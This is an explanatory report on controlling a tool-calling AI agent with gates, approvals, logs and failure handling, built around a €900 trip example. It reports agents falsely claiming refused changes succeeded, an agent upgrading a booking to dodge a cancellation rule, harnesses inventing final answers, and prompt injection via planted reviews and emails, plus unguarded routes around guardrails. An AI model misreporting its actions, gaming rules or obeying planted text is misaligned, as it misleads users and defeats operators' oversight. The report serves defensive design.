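# Policy checks, approvals, audit logs and failure handling when one AI agent calls tools in sequence

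## What it means for one agent to call tools in sequence

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf with the help of external tools. An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot contact an airline or open a calendar by itself, so developers supply tools, which are functions in ordinary code, and describe each one to the model by its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts.

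When the model needs a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments, such as the route and date for a flight search. Software outside the model, called the harness, carries out the request. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either proposes another call or writes its final answer. The loop also ends if a reply hits a length limit or the model refuses to continue. The harness must handle these cases too, because the task may be only half done.

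The model only requests a tool call, so the developer can run a check, consult a person or write a log entry before the tool runs. Ready-made loops can hide this step. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes one such loop and advises developers who need human approval, custom logging or conditional execution to write their own. Web search and a few other tools run on the provider's servers, so the developer cannot intervene before each call. Anthropic explains that the model may search several times before the developer's code receives anything.

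### Who chooses the order

Either the developer or the model can choose the order of tool calls, even when the resulting sequence is the same. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework presents this as a design choice. In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the order in code. For example, the code might search for flights, book one, then search for hotels, with a model at most filling in details within a step. Microsoft recommends fixed workflows for processes that have their own rules, such as a document that must always go through drafting, review and approval in that order. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) defines an autonomous agent as one that chooses its tools, their order and when to stop.

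The fixed order makes a workflow predictable but less flexible. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* warns that a rigid pipeline adapts badly to changing conditions and cannot easily skip an unnecessary step. An agent planning a trip could look for hotels before it commits to a flight and discover in time that the city is full, but the developer cannot know in advance whether it will. A check on an agent therefore has to be at a point that every call passes through, whereas a workflow's developer can place one at a known point in the code.

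A third arrangement splits the work among several agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes two forms: a manager agent that calls specialised agents as tools, and a group of equals that pass the task from one to the next. Using several agents adds a risk, because one agent can invent a fact and the next can accept it as true, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. Vendors' guides often use "sequential" for a pipeline of several agents. This report uses it for the tool calls of a single agent, with one model and one conversation. Google Cloud and OpenAI both advise developers to start with a single agent.

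### A trip for €900

Suppose a user wants a conference trip for at most €900 (the figures are illustrative). The agent makes five calls. It searches for flights, books one for €420 on a non-refundable fare, searches for hotels, books a room for €390 with free cancellation, and creates a calendar entry that emails an invitation to a colleague. The total is €810.

The two searches are read calls, which only fetch information. The other three are write calls, which change something in the world, so it matters whether anyone can undo the change. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines a reversible action as one with an exact inverse that restores the earlier state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring things to an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

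| Call | Kind | Class | What remains after an attempt to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights | Read | No effect | Nothing to undo |
| Book flight, €420, non-refundable | Write | Irreversible | Cancelling frees the seat, but the money is gone |
| Search hotels | Read | No effect | Nothing to undo |
| Book hotel, €390, free cancellation | Write | Compensable | The money returns; the hotel keeps a record, and the room may go to someone else |
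| Create calendar entry and email invitation | Write | Irreversible | The entry disappears, but the colleague has the email |

The flight is a limiting case of a compensable action. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee, and on a non-refundable fare the fee equals the price. *POLAR* (2026), a system that looks for a way to undo a call before letting it run, treats compensability as a matter of degree. It multiplies the score of a compensable call by one minus a weight for the loss, so a total loss, with weight 1, brings the score to zero, the same as for a call with no remedy. *POLAR* also has a category for calls that stay reversible only while some condition holds. The hotel fits this category well because free cancellation normally expires at a deadline, after which the room is as final a purchase as the flight.

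Without the emailed invitation, the calendar entry would be the most harmless write in the chain. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A private calendar entry meets all three, but emailing the invitation breaks the third.

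Even so, the published schemes disagree on how to classify such a call. Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible. If the notification is incidental, they class the change by whether it can itself be recovered, and they concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a severity scale for harmful agent actions, lists creating a calendar event as reversible but grades it as more severe if the arguments include an external participant. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives sending email as a standard example of an irreversible act, while Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction. A correction may fix the colleague's diary, but it does not recover a train fare the colleague has already paid because of the first message. In the trip example, telling the colleague is part of the purpose,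 so the stricter label, irreversible, fits.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 real tools in a draft registry, and then one co-author, working with AI suggestions, rated a sample. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were stricter. A single reviewer's ratings cannot show which labels are right, but the differences came largely from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the arguments of the call and the setting, so a label based only on a tool's name may be unreliable.

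### What a chain makes easier, and harder

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) defines a chain as a linear pipeline in which the output of one step feeds the next. This structure has advantages for controlling an agent. Every call that the harness runs takes the same path, so one check can cover them all. The calls have a definite order, so a log can show what the agent had learned before each decision. Nothing is in progress between calls, so the harness can stop cleanly there. Models can request several calls in a single reply, and a harness that runs them simultaneously loses both the definite order and the clean stopping points between those calls.

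The same structure lets an error in one call affect later calls. If the agent searches for flights in the wrong week, the flight booking still succeeds. The agent takes the hotel dates from the flight, so the hotel booking succeeds too, and the colleague receives an invitation for the wrong days. Four of the five calls did exactly what the agent asked and were still wrong. Text also carries forward, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. A hotel description that the model read at the third step is still in its context when it writes the invitation at the fifth.

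### The arithmetic of five steps

If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If an agent makes five tool calls in sequence and each has a 95% chance of success, almost one run in four fails somewhere. For the whole run to succeed 95% of the time, each call would have to succeed about 99% of the time. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *N* steps succeed with probability *p*ᴺ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to calculate that the success rate of the whole run falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 95% per step, a run of fourteen steps is more likely to fail than succeed. Real services can do somewhat better than 95%. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports a clinical pilot in which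 creating an order in an electronic health record succeeded in 97.08% of attempts. Five calls at that rate would all succeed about 86% of the time.

The weak assumption in multiplying success rates is that the steps are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a coin. If two steps both succeed on heads, each works half the time and so does the pair. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each still works half the time, but the pair never does. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases, which is wrong. If each of the trip's five steps succeeds 95% of the time, all five can succeed in anywhere from 75% to 95% of runs. The figure is 75% if no two steps ever fail together and 95% if they always do, for example because one expired login blocks every service. Multiplying gives 77%, near the bottom of that range.

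Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the agent can't recover from an error. If it could repeat any failed step once, with the same independent 95% chance, the success rate would rise to 99.75% for each step and almost 99% for the trip. A search is easy to repeat, but repeating a flight booking that only appeared to fail may buy a second ticket.

How well an agent performs after an error also depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues gave models a trivial task, keeping a running sum of numbers from a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it should matter less for agents that use them. Edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running the older GPT-4 model, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of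 the time after a failed edit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites this result but cautions that task difficulty may explain part of such gaps, since hard tasks produce both the first failure and the next.

### Where the trouble comes from

The first source is the model itself. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 42% of them, the original fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information. In 26%, it was a fabrication, such as a made-up placeholder that an agent passed to a tool as if it were real data. In the main set of 88 runs, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through and surfaced much later. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Because the sample contains only failed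 multi-agent runs, it can't be used to estimate how often a single agent planning a trip would go wrong. Judging by these runs, though, the wrong-week flight looks like a typical case. The hotel search might well display the conference dates, and the agent might overlook them.

The second source is prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an assistant researching a vacation that reads hidden instructions in a comment or review, which might steer it to the wrong listing or aim to steal the user's card details. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and developers may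 never fully fix this. David C therefore recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read. In *INFUSE* (2026), a substantial fraction of 41,824 test attacks on 19 models succeeded, and greater capability did not by itself make a model robust.

The third source is faults in the services and in the harness that connects to them. An airline's server may reject a valid request or be down altogether. Worse, it may time out, so that the agent cannot tell whether it has a ticket. The harness can also fail and hide the failure. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs of one system had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The equivalent for the trip would be a confirmation for a hotel that was never booked.

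### The life of one step

A controlled harness takes each call through the same stages. For the flight booking they run as follows.

1. Propose. The model requests a booking for a particular flight at €420.
2. Check. A gate, meaning a check between the model and the tool, compares the request with the operator's rules and allows it, rejects it or sends it for approval.
3. Approve, if needed. A person, or an automated reviewer acting in a person's place, decides whether this booking may go ahead.
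4. Record the intent. The harness writes down what it is about to do, so that a crash in the next moment leaves a trace.
5. Execute. The harness sends the booking to the airline.
6. Record the result. The harness logs the confirmation, the error or the lack of any answer.
7. Continue, retry or halt. With a confirmation in hand, the harness returns the result to the model, which can move on to hotels. After a failure it may try again, or stop so that no further step starts, and then undo earlier steps or pass the unfinished trip to a person.

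## Checking each call before it runs

Suppose the operator of the travel agent has a rule that no trip may exceed the user's budget. A developer can put this rule in the model's instructions, in a filter on the text going into or out of the model, in a gate between the model and the booking tool, or in the tool itself. Putting the rule in the instructions or the filter makes an over-budget booking less likely, but only a gate or the tool can block the booking call itself.

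### Four places for a rule

The easiest place to put a rule is in the model's prompt, because the developer only has to write a sentence and models mostly follow it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a prompt is not an enforcement point, because nothing independent of the model can deny the call. They still see value in training models to follow rules, because that reduces the number of bad calls that reach the outer checks.

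Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared telling a model what it had already done with enforcing a rule against repeating it. Their agents worked through projects in which each step was to run once, unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat. Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B got 38% of projects entirely right. An accurate checklist of finished steps raised this to 55%, though in one example the agent acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done and then repeated it. A direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done", raised the figure to 84%, and a gate that refused actions that broke the rule brought it to 98%. These results are for the model without step-by-step reasoning; the gaps were narrower when it used such reasoning.

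Earlier actions in a conversation can also make a model less likely to follow policy. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on queues of ten items, such as refunds, in which one item exceeded the approval limit. After handling one similar item correctly, even recently released models became more likely to process the forbidden one. The prompt did not state the rule, so a clear instruction might have helped.

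A text filter has too little information to judge a tool call. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, an input guardrail checks the user's first message and an output guardrail checks the final answer. In the trip example, the input guardrail would check a harmless request for a conference trip, and the output guardrail would check a confirmation after the agent had bought the ticket. By default, the input guardrail runs at the same time as the model, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that tools may already have run by the time the guardrail triggers. Developers can make it finish first, but it still does not check tool calls. AWS similarly warns in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* that its guardrails on the model do not cover data that flows through tools.

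| Place | When it acts | What it can see | Can it refuse one call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | While the model writes | The whole conversation | No, the model may ignore them |
| Text filter | Before the first turn or after the last | The user's message or the final answer | No, it can only end the run or withhold the answer |
| Gate | After the proposal, before execution | Tool name, arguments and any records it can read | Yes |
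| Tool | During execution | Its own data and the caller's credentials | Yes |

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check nearer the resource is harder to get around but has less information about the task than one nearer the model. For example, the airline's server can refuse a seat that someone else has taken, but it has no information about the €900 budget.

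### Every route to the tool

A gate protects only against calls that pass through it. The long-standing computer security principle of complete mediation requires checking every access at the moment of use, but agent software does not always do this. OpenAI's tool guardrails apply to functions that the developer defines, but not to tools that OpenAI hosts or to the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer. According to a later edition of the documentation, handoffs to another agent also bypass these guardrails.

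A travel agent with a guarded booking tool and an unguarded computer tool could therefore buy the same ticket on the airline's website. The developer can remove the second route, add a check to it, or give only the guarded tool access to the payment card.

In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) placed a gateway in front of ten simulated business systems so they could test agents safely. Agents could reach the systems through named tools or by sending web requests directly, and the gateway covered both routes. It treated a tool call as a write unless the tool was marked read-only. One tool accepted complete commands for Amazon's cloud as text, so its name didn't show whether a call would list files or delete them. The gateway had to read the command to find the operation.

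### The gate as a function

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

The state is whatever the gate can look up, such as the reservation database. The gate changes nothing and calls no model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. An operator can add a third outcome, "ask", for calls that a person should see.

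For the flight booking, the model proposes the tool `book_flight` with a flight number, dates and a price of €420. The state contains the €900 budget, the €0 spent so far and the airline's search results. The gate could then run four checks:

1. The flight appears in the search results, so the check passes.
2. The airline's listed price matches the €420 in the call, so the check passes.
3. The amount spent plus the new price is 0 + 420 = 420, which is within 900, so the check passes.
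4. The fare is non-refundable. If the operator wants a person to see such fares, the gate returns "ask", and otherwise it returns "allow".

The second check is needed because the model wrote the arguments and may have got them wrong. If the model put €420 in the call for a ticket that costs €1,420, a gate that relied on that figure would approve it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) guards against this with gates that accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a sentence in a hotel review claiming that the user has approved a payment has no effect. A false value in a structured field would still get through, because the gate accepts those fields as true.

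The gate can catch the flight in the wrong week only if the conference dates are in its state as data. If they appear only in an email the agent has read, the gate can't check the flight against them with a simple comparison.

### When a gate rejects a call, or crashes

With OpenAI's kit, a developer can set a guardrail to skip the tool and return a message to the model, or to raise an error that halts the run. Reddy and colleagues return a message with a reason so that the agent can plan again. For a €950 flight, a useful message would give the limit and the €50 excess, and say that nothing has been booked.

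Even a clear message may not help. On one task in Reddy and colleagues' experiments, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. In most of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, the gateway returned an error for every attempted change, stating that nothing had changed. False claims were still the most common violation, occurring in 290 of 2,304 runs. Typically, the agent told a customer or colleague that the refused change had gone through. The harness should therefore limit repeated attempts and take the list of completed bookings from its own records instead of the model's summary.

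The gate's own code can also fail. A gate that fails open then lets the call through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in a gate would not block good calls. For agents doing authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or is unavailable. JevAct, a system described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), can let a call through even when its gate is working. After two rejected drafts of a write call, it runs the next one unchecked so that the agent can't get stuck.

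Failing open is reasonable in a benchmark, where a bad booking costs nothing. On the trip, it risks losing €420 permanently, whereas failing closed causes some delay and perhaps a higher fare. Failing open also lets anyone who can crash the gate switch it off. A sensible default is to fail closed for writes and open for ordinary reads such as searches, since they change nothing. A search that would send private data to an outside service should also fail closed.

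### What four gates changed

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline part of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that read and write a reservation database. After each of the 50 tasks, a scorer compares the database with its expected final state.

Many of the airline tools are policy-permissive, meaning that they run any well-formed call even if the policy forbids it. For example, the cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it regardless of the fare rules. The benchmark's retail tools are self-enforcing, meaning that they check the rules themselves. If the agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error that the agent can respond to.

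With permissive tools, violations can go unnoticed. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with the model gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error. Real services often enforce some rules but not others. For example, an airline's server enforces the airline's own rules, but not the user's budget or an employer's travel policy.

The researchers wrote four gates by hand and later compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. They counted a block as correct if the solution did not include that write.

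| What the gate blocks | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Writes to a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage changes with wrong charges or removed bags | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Together the gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repetition with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks five times out of five, up from 8%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The smaller rise on the other tasks could be due to chance.

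With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers ran this test only once, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. With the gates, gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The gate looks up the facts in the database, so the lie doesn't affect it.

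Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost the whole gain, but their own removal test supports this only weakly. Removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by 2 points, far less than the 12 points it is supposed to explain, while removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. Differences this small may be noise, but they leave each gate's contribution uncertain. The evidence on the baggage gate is clearer and worse, since 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a change that the correct solution makes.

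Gates added little where tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with gates, partly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected retries. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where bad calls generally return errors, a gate that checked whether each call matched a known tool was never triggered in 200 entries.

The study has two further weaknesses. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy but tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout, and part of the gain may come from the rejection message, which prompts the agent to reconsider. *Think Before You Act* tested the second possibility by returning every write once without checking it. This left GPT-4.1 at 50% success, while real checks raised it to 72%. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, however, returning every write once helped as much as the full gate, raising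 the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%.

### Do newer models still break the rules?

OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024 and gpt-5.2 in December 2025, so results for these two models don't show how often current models attempt forbidden writes. Results from later tests are mixed.

*Soteria* (2026) counted 29 rule violations by GPT-5.4-mini over the 50 airline tasks. In one, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled both, and the benchmark gave it full marks. A gate that checks only the current state of the reservation might allow the cancellation, because the booking is by then in business class. Catching this workaround requires a rule about earlier steps.

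Other models rarely triggered a check. JevAct sent back 8 drafts per 100 airline runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 per 100 for Qwen3.8-27B. Zhang and colleagues' gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on the airline benchmark from 39% to 54%. It changed nothing for the smaller but newer Qwen3.6-35B, which already seldom broke the policy.

The broadest recent figures come from Sadon and colleagues, who tested 19 models in October 2026 and found a violation of some kind in 40% of runs. The best four models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, had violations in 22% to 24% of runs. Only 13 of the 2,304 runs contained an action that a stated policy forbade, almost always an attempt to delete records that the company had to keep. Few of the 41 tasks gave the agent a reason to take a forbidden action, so this rate is not an estimate of how often agents do so elsewhere. False claims,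 obedience to planted text and disclosures of sensitive data were far more common. A gate can check who will receive a message much more easily than whether the message is true.

A gate's precision matters more as violations become rarer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 write calls, 10 of them forbidden, and the gate blocks all 10 along with 2% of the good calls. It then blocks about 20 good calls, or two for every forbidden one. If 300 of the calls were forbidden, the same gate would block 14 good calls and 300 forbidden ones. A better model is likely to make fewer forbidden calls, so an operator who switches to one should audit the gates again. A gate that precisely checks non-refundable purchases is still worth keeping even if it seldom fires, because a single wrong ticket costs as much as before.

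### From a written policy to gates

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time for every policy. Yu and colleagues, at the company Corners, published NOMOS in October 2026 to automate the work. It turns a written policy into gates in four stages:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when this condition holds". It must choose conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. The system repeats this five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produce.
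3. Code compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the reservation is in basic economy.

The third stage found defects in 29 of 79 airline candidate rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the login. Another candidate required the customer's confirmation even for read-only calls, such as checking a flight's status. Others depended on an argument the tool does not have. After removing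 duplicates and unstable candidates, NOMOS kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues switched all these checks off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. A more capable commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake, so a better translator would still need the checks. The checks examine rules one at a time, so they can miss cases where two rules that are each sound block each other.

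A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong policy. One telecom policy required the agent to verify that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded runs made without a gate. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Any operator with old logs can run the same test before turning on a gate.

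### What the refusals cost

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled gates on τ²-bench with the open-weight model gemma-4-26B, in 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs per condition. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules so that the gates would not be graded by their own rules. The "other writes" row in the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
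|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Other writes | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

In retail the agent stayed about as active as before, but in the airline runs it carried out only a third as many writes, and the gate refused 226 attempts. A gate that blocked everything would also have no violations, so evaluating this one requires knowing how much legitimate work it prevented along with the forbidden calls.

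The number of acceptable airline writes barely changed, from 119 to 113, which suggests that the gate blocked few of them. But that depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation rule, which requires an explicit "yes" before a change and accounted for 61% of the refusals. The figures above assume that each "yes" covers one write. If a single "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rate without the gate was 36.8%, and about 223 of the 353 writes were acceptable. In that case the gate roughly halved the number of acceptable writes, although the customer may not have needed some of them.

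To check individual refusals, Yu and colleagues asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the policy allowed 43 airline calls that the gate would have blocked in runs that succeeded without it. The model judged that 21 were allowed, but 18 of these depended on the same confirmation question. The other three were clear errors by the gate, and the researchers found a fourth. In all four, the customer wanted a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows even for basic economy. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake and had matched all 228 refusals in a larger comparison, so agreement between two sets of rules is weak evidence that either is right.

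Task success rose in the airline runs, but a very restrictive gate can score well on this benchmark. Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with the gate. The gated agent carried out only 28 writes in 250 runs, yet 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. In many of these tasks, the right outcome must be to leave the database alone. An operator whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes should not expect the same improvement.

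A different set of tests shows how much a rule can reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. For this benchmark, NOMOS compiled rules that allowed many writes only if the user had named the target, such as a recipient or a hotel. On tasks in the chat program Slack, these rules stopped every attack, but success on tasks without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users often ask the agent to act on something it must first find by reading. On travel tasks, success fell only from 75% to 70%.

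The conference trip resembles the Slack tasks in this respect. The user named a budget and an event but no hotel, so such a rule would block the room the agent was supposed to find. The operator could allow any hotel the search tool returns, but that would also allow a planted listing.

### Code or a model as the checker

The checks described so far are all deterministic code. A language model can instead read the conversation and the proposed call, then decide whether the policy permits the call.

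Checking calls with code is much faster than checking them with a model. In Yu and colleagues' test, a code gate took about three millionths of a second per decision. They also built a checker based on PolicyGuard, an existing design in which a model reads the dialogue before each state-changing call. This checker made 347 model calls over 250 runs and lengthened the average run from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, with no significant difference in task success. When the checker used a smaller local model, 16% of tasks were solved five times out of five, compared with 32% for the gate.

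Cost is less of an obstacle. *Think Before You Act* estimates that using a commercial language model as a checker adds one to three cents per airline task. A decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed answers without writing text, costs less than a fifth of a cent. Both amounts are trivial compared with the price of a €420 flight, though the delay may matter to a service that answers thousands of customers at once.

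A checker's accuracy depends on what it has to decide. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, *Think Before You Act* measured 50% success on airline tasks without checks, 57.1% with a decision model's questions alone, 68% with code alone and 72% with both. These are single runs of 50 tasks, so the gap between 68% and 72% means little. Models are unreliable on plain facts. In Yu and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the hand-written rules gave different verdicts on 77 calls. The model had the facts wrong in 30 of these, and the rules had missed a violation in three. In four cases, for instance, the model classed a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour window. Most of the other disagreements were about what the policy meant.

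Structured inputs can narrow the gap between language-model checkers and coded rules. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote one policy as logical rules, as conventional code and as instructions to a language model, and gave all three the same structured facts about each call. All three judged 20 test scenarios correctly. The test was small, but it suggests that some errors blamed on the checker come from making it extract the facts from a long conversation.

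Some rules can't be translated exactly into code. For example, an airline may allow a cancellation if insurance covers the customer's reason, and someone has to interpret that reason. Yu and colleagues' code-based gates mishandled requests that a model could have understood. The gates checked whether a user had asked for a change by searching the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". They blocked a request to "add an event" because "add" was not on the list. They also allowed a calendar entry that came from planted instructions, because the user had asked for something else, an email.

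Letting a model's interpretation block calls has its own risks. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on PM-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent must recognise from free text when an action is due, a 35-billion-parameter agent did worse than it had with the conversation alone. Text planted in the conversation can also mislead a model that reads it, a risk that doesn't apply to code that compares two prices.

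JevAct therefore uses code to compute dates, amounts and counts from tool records, and a decision model to answer narrow questions about the conversation. A "no" counts against a call only if the model puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. For the hotel booking, code would check the price and the cancellation deadline, and the model would judge whether the room fits what the user asked for.

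Even this combination checks only what its questions cover. *Think Before You Act* examined 260 write calls and found 101 incorrect, but 42 of those failed none of the compiled questions. The questions captured the airline's policy, but these calls went against what the customer wanted. The flight in the wrong week is this kind of error, because it is within budget and breaks no company rule.

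## Rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose the operator replaces the budget check with a simpler rule that no single booking may cost more than €500. The agent books the €420 flight and then chooses a hotel at €490 instead of €390. Both bookings pass, but together they cost €910, €10 over the user's budget. A limit of €450 per booking would prevent this, but it would also block a €500 flight followed by a €300 hotel, which is within budget. To enforce the €900 cap, the gate has to track what the agent has already spent.

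The invitation raises a similar problem. The call that sends it is ordinary and doesn't show whether the email address came from the user or from a hotel's web page. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking agent that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The last call looks equally normal in both runs. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the transaction lookup returned, but in the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a planted email.

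A gate can catch such cases if it keeps a record of which steps are complete, how much the agent has spent and where each value came from.

### Required order

A rule about order can be written as a small state machine, which is a list of states and the calls allowed in each. For example, the operator may want the agent to book the hotel only after the airline has confirmed the flight, and to send the invitation only after both the flight and the hotel are confirmed.

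| State | Write call allowed | What moves the trip to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing booked | Book flight | The airline confirms |
| Flight booked | Book hotel | The hotel confirms |
| Both booked | Send invitation | The calendar service confirms |
| Invitation sent | None | |

The agent books the flight, the airline confirms, and the trip moves to "flight booked". This state allows only a hotel booking, so if the agent proposes the invitation now, the gate rejects the call and returns an error identifying the missing step. Once the hotel has confirmed, the gate allows the same invitation. The last row also prevents a second invitation.

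American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes such a control, which the company calls tool sequence guardrails. Before each call, the software checks that the required steps are complete, that the call fits the current point in the workflow and that the agent has not exceeded a limit on repeats. If an agent tries to make a transfer before the approval step has finished, the guardrail rejects the request and reports which prerequisite is missing. The company gives no measured results and does not say which of its services use the control.

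A rule that checks only the names of earlier tool calls is often too weak. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail agent that must identify the customer before it opens an order. The rule also requires that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to that customer. Otherwise a customer could log in and read someone else's order. Likewise, the travel gate needs a confirmed flight for this trip, and a confirmation from last month's trip should not count.

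A later change can also make a completed step out of date. FORGE, the system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), lets a coding agent publish its work only if every edit has since passed a security scan, so an edit made after the last scan requires a new one. If the travel agent moves the flight to another day after booking the hotel, the state machine should likewise go back to "flight booked" until the agent has corrected the hotel dates.

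### Running totals

To enforce the budget, the gate needs to count confirmed and pending amounts separately, because a booking it has allowed may not have been confirmed yet. The table shows both amounts after each event. The gate adds the new price to the two amounts and compares the total with €900.

| Event | Sum checked | Decision | Confirmed | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes flight, €420 | €420 | Allow | €0 | €420 |
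| Airline confirms | | | €420 | €0 |
| Agent proposes hotel, €490 | €910 | Reject | €420 | €0 |
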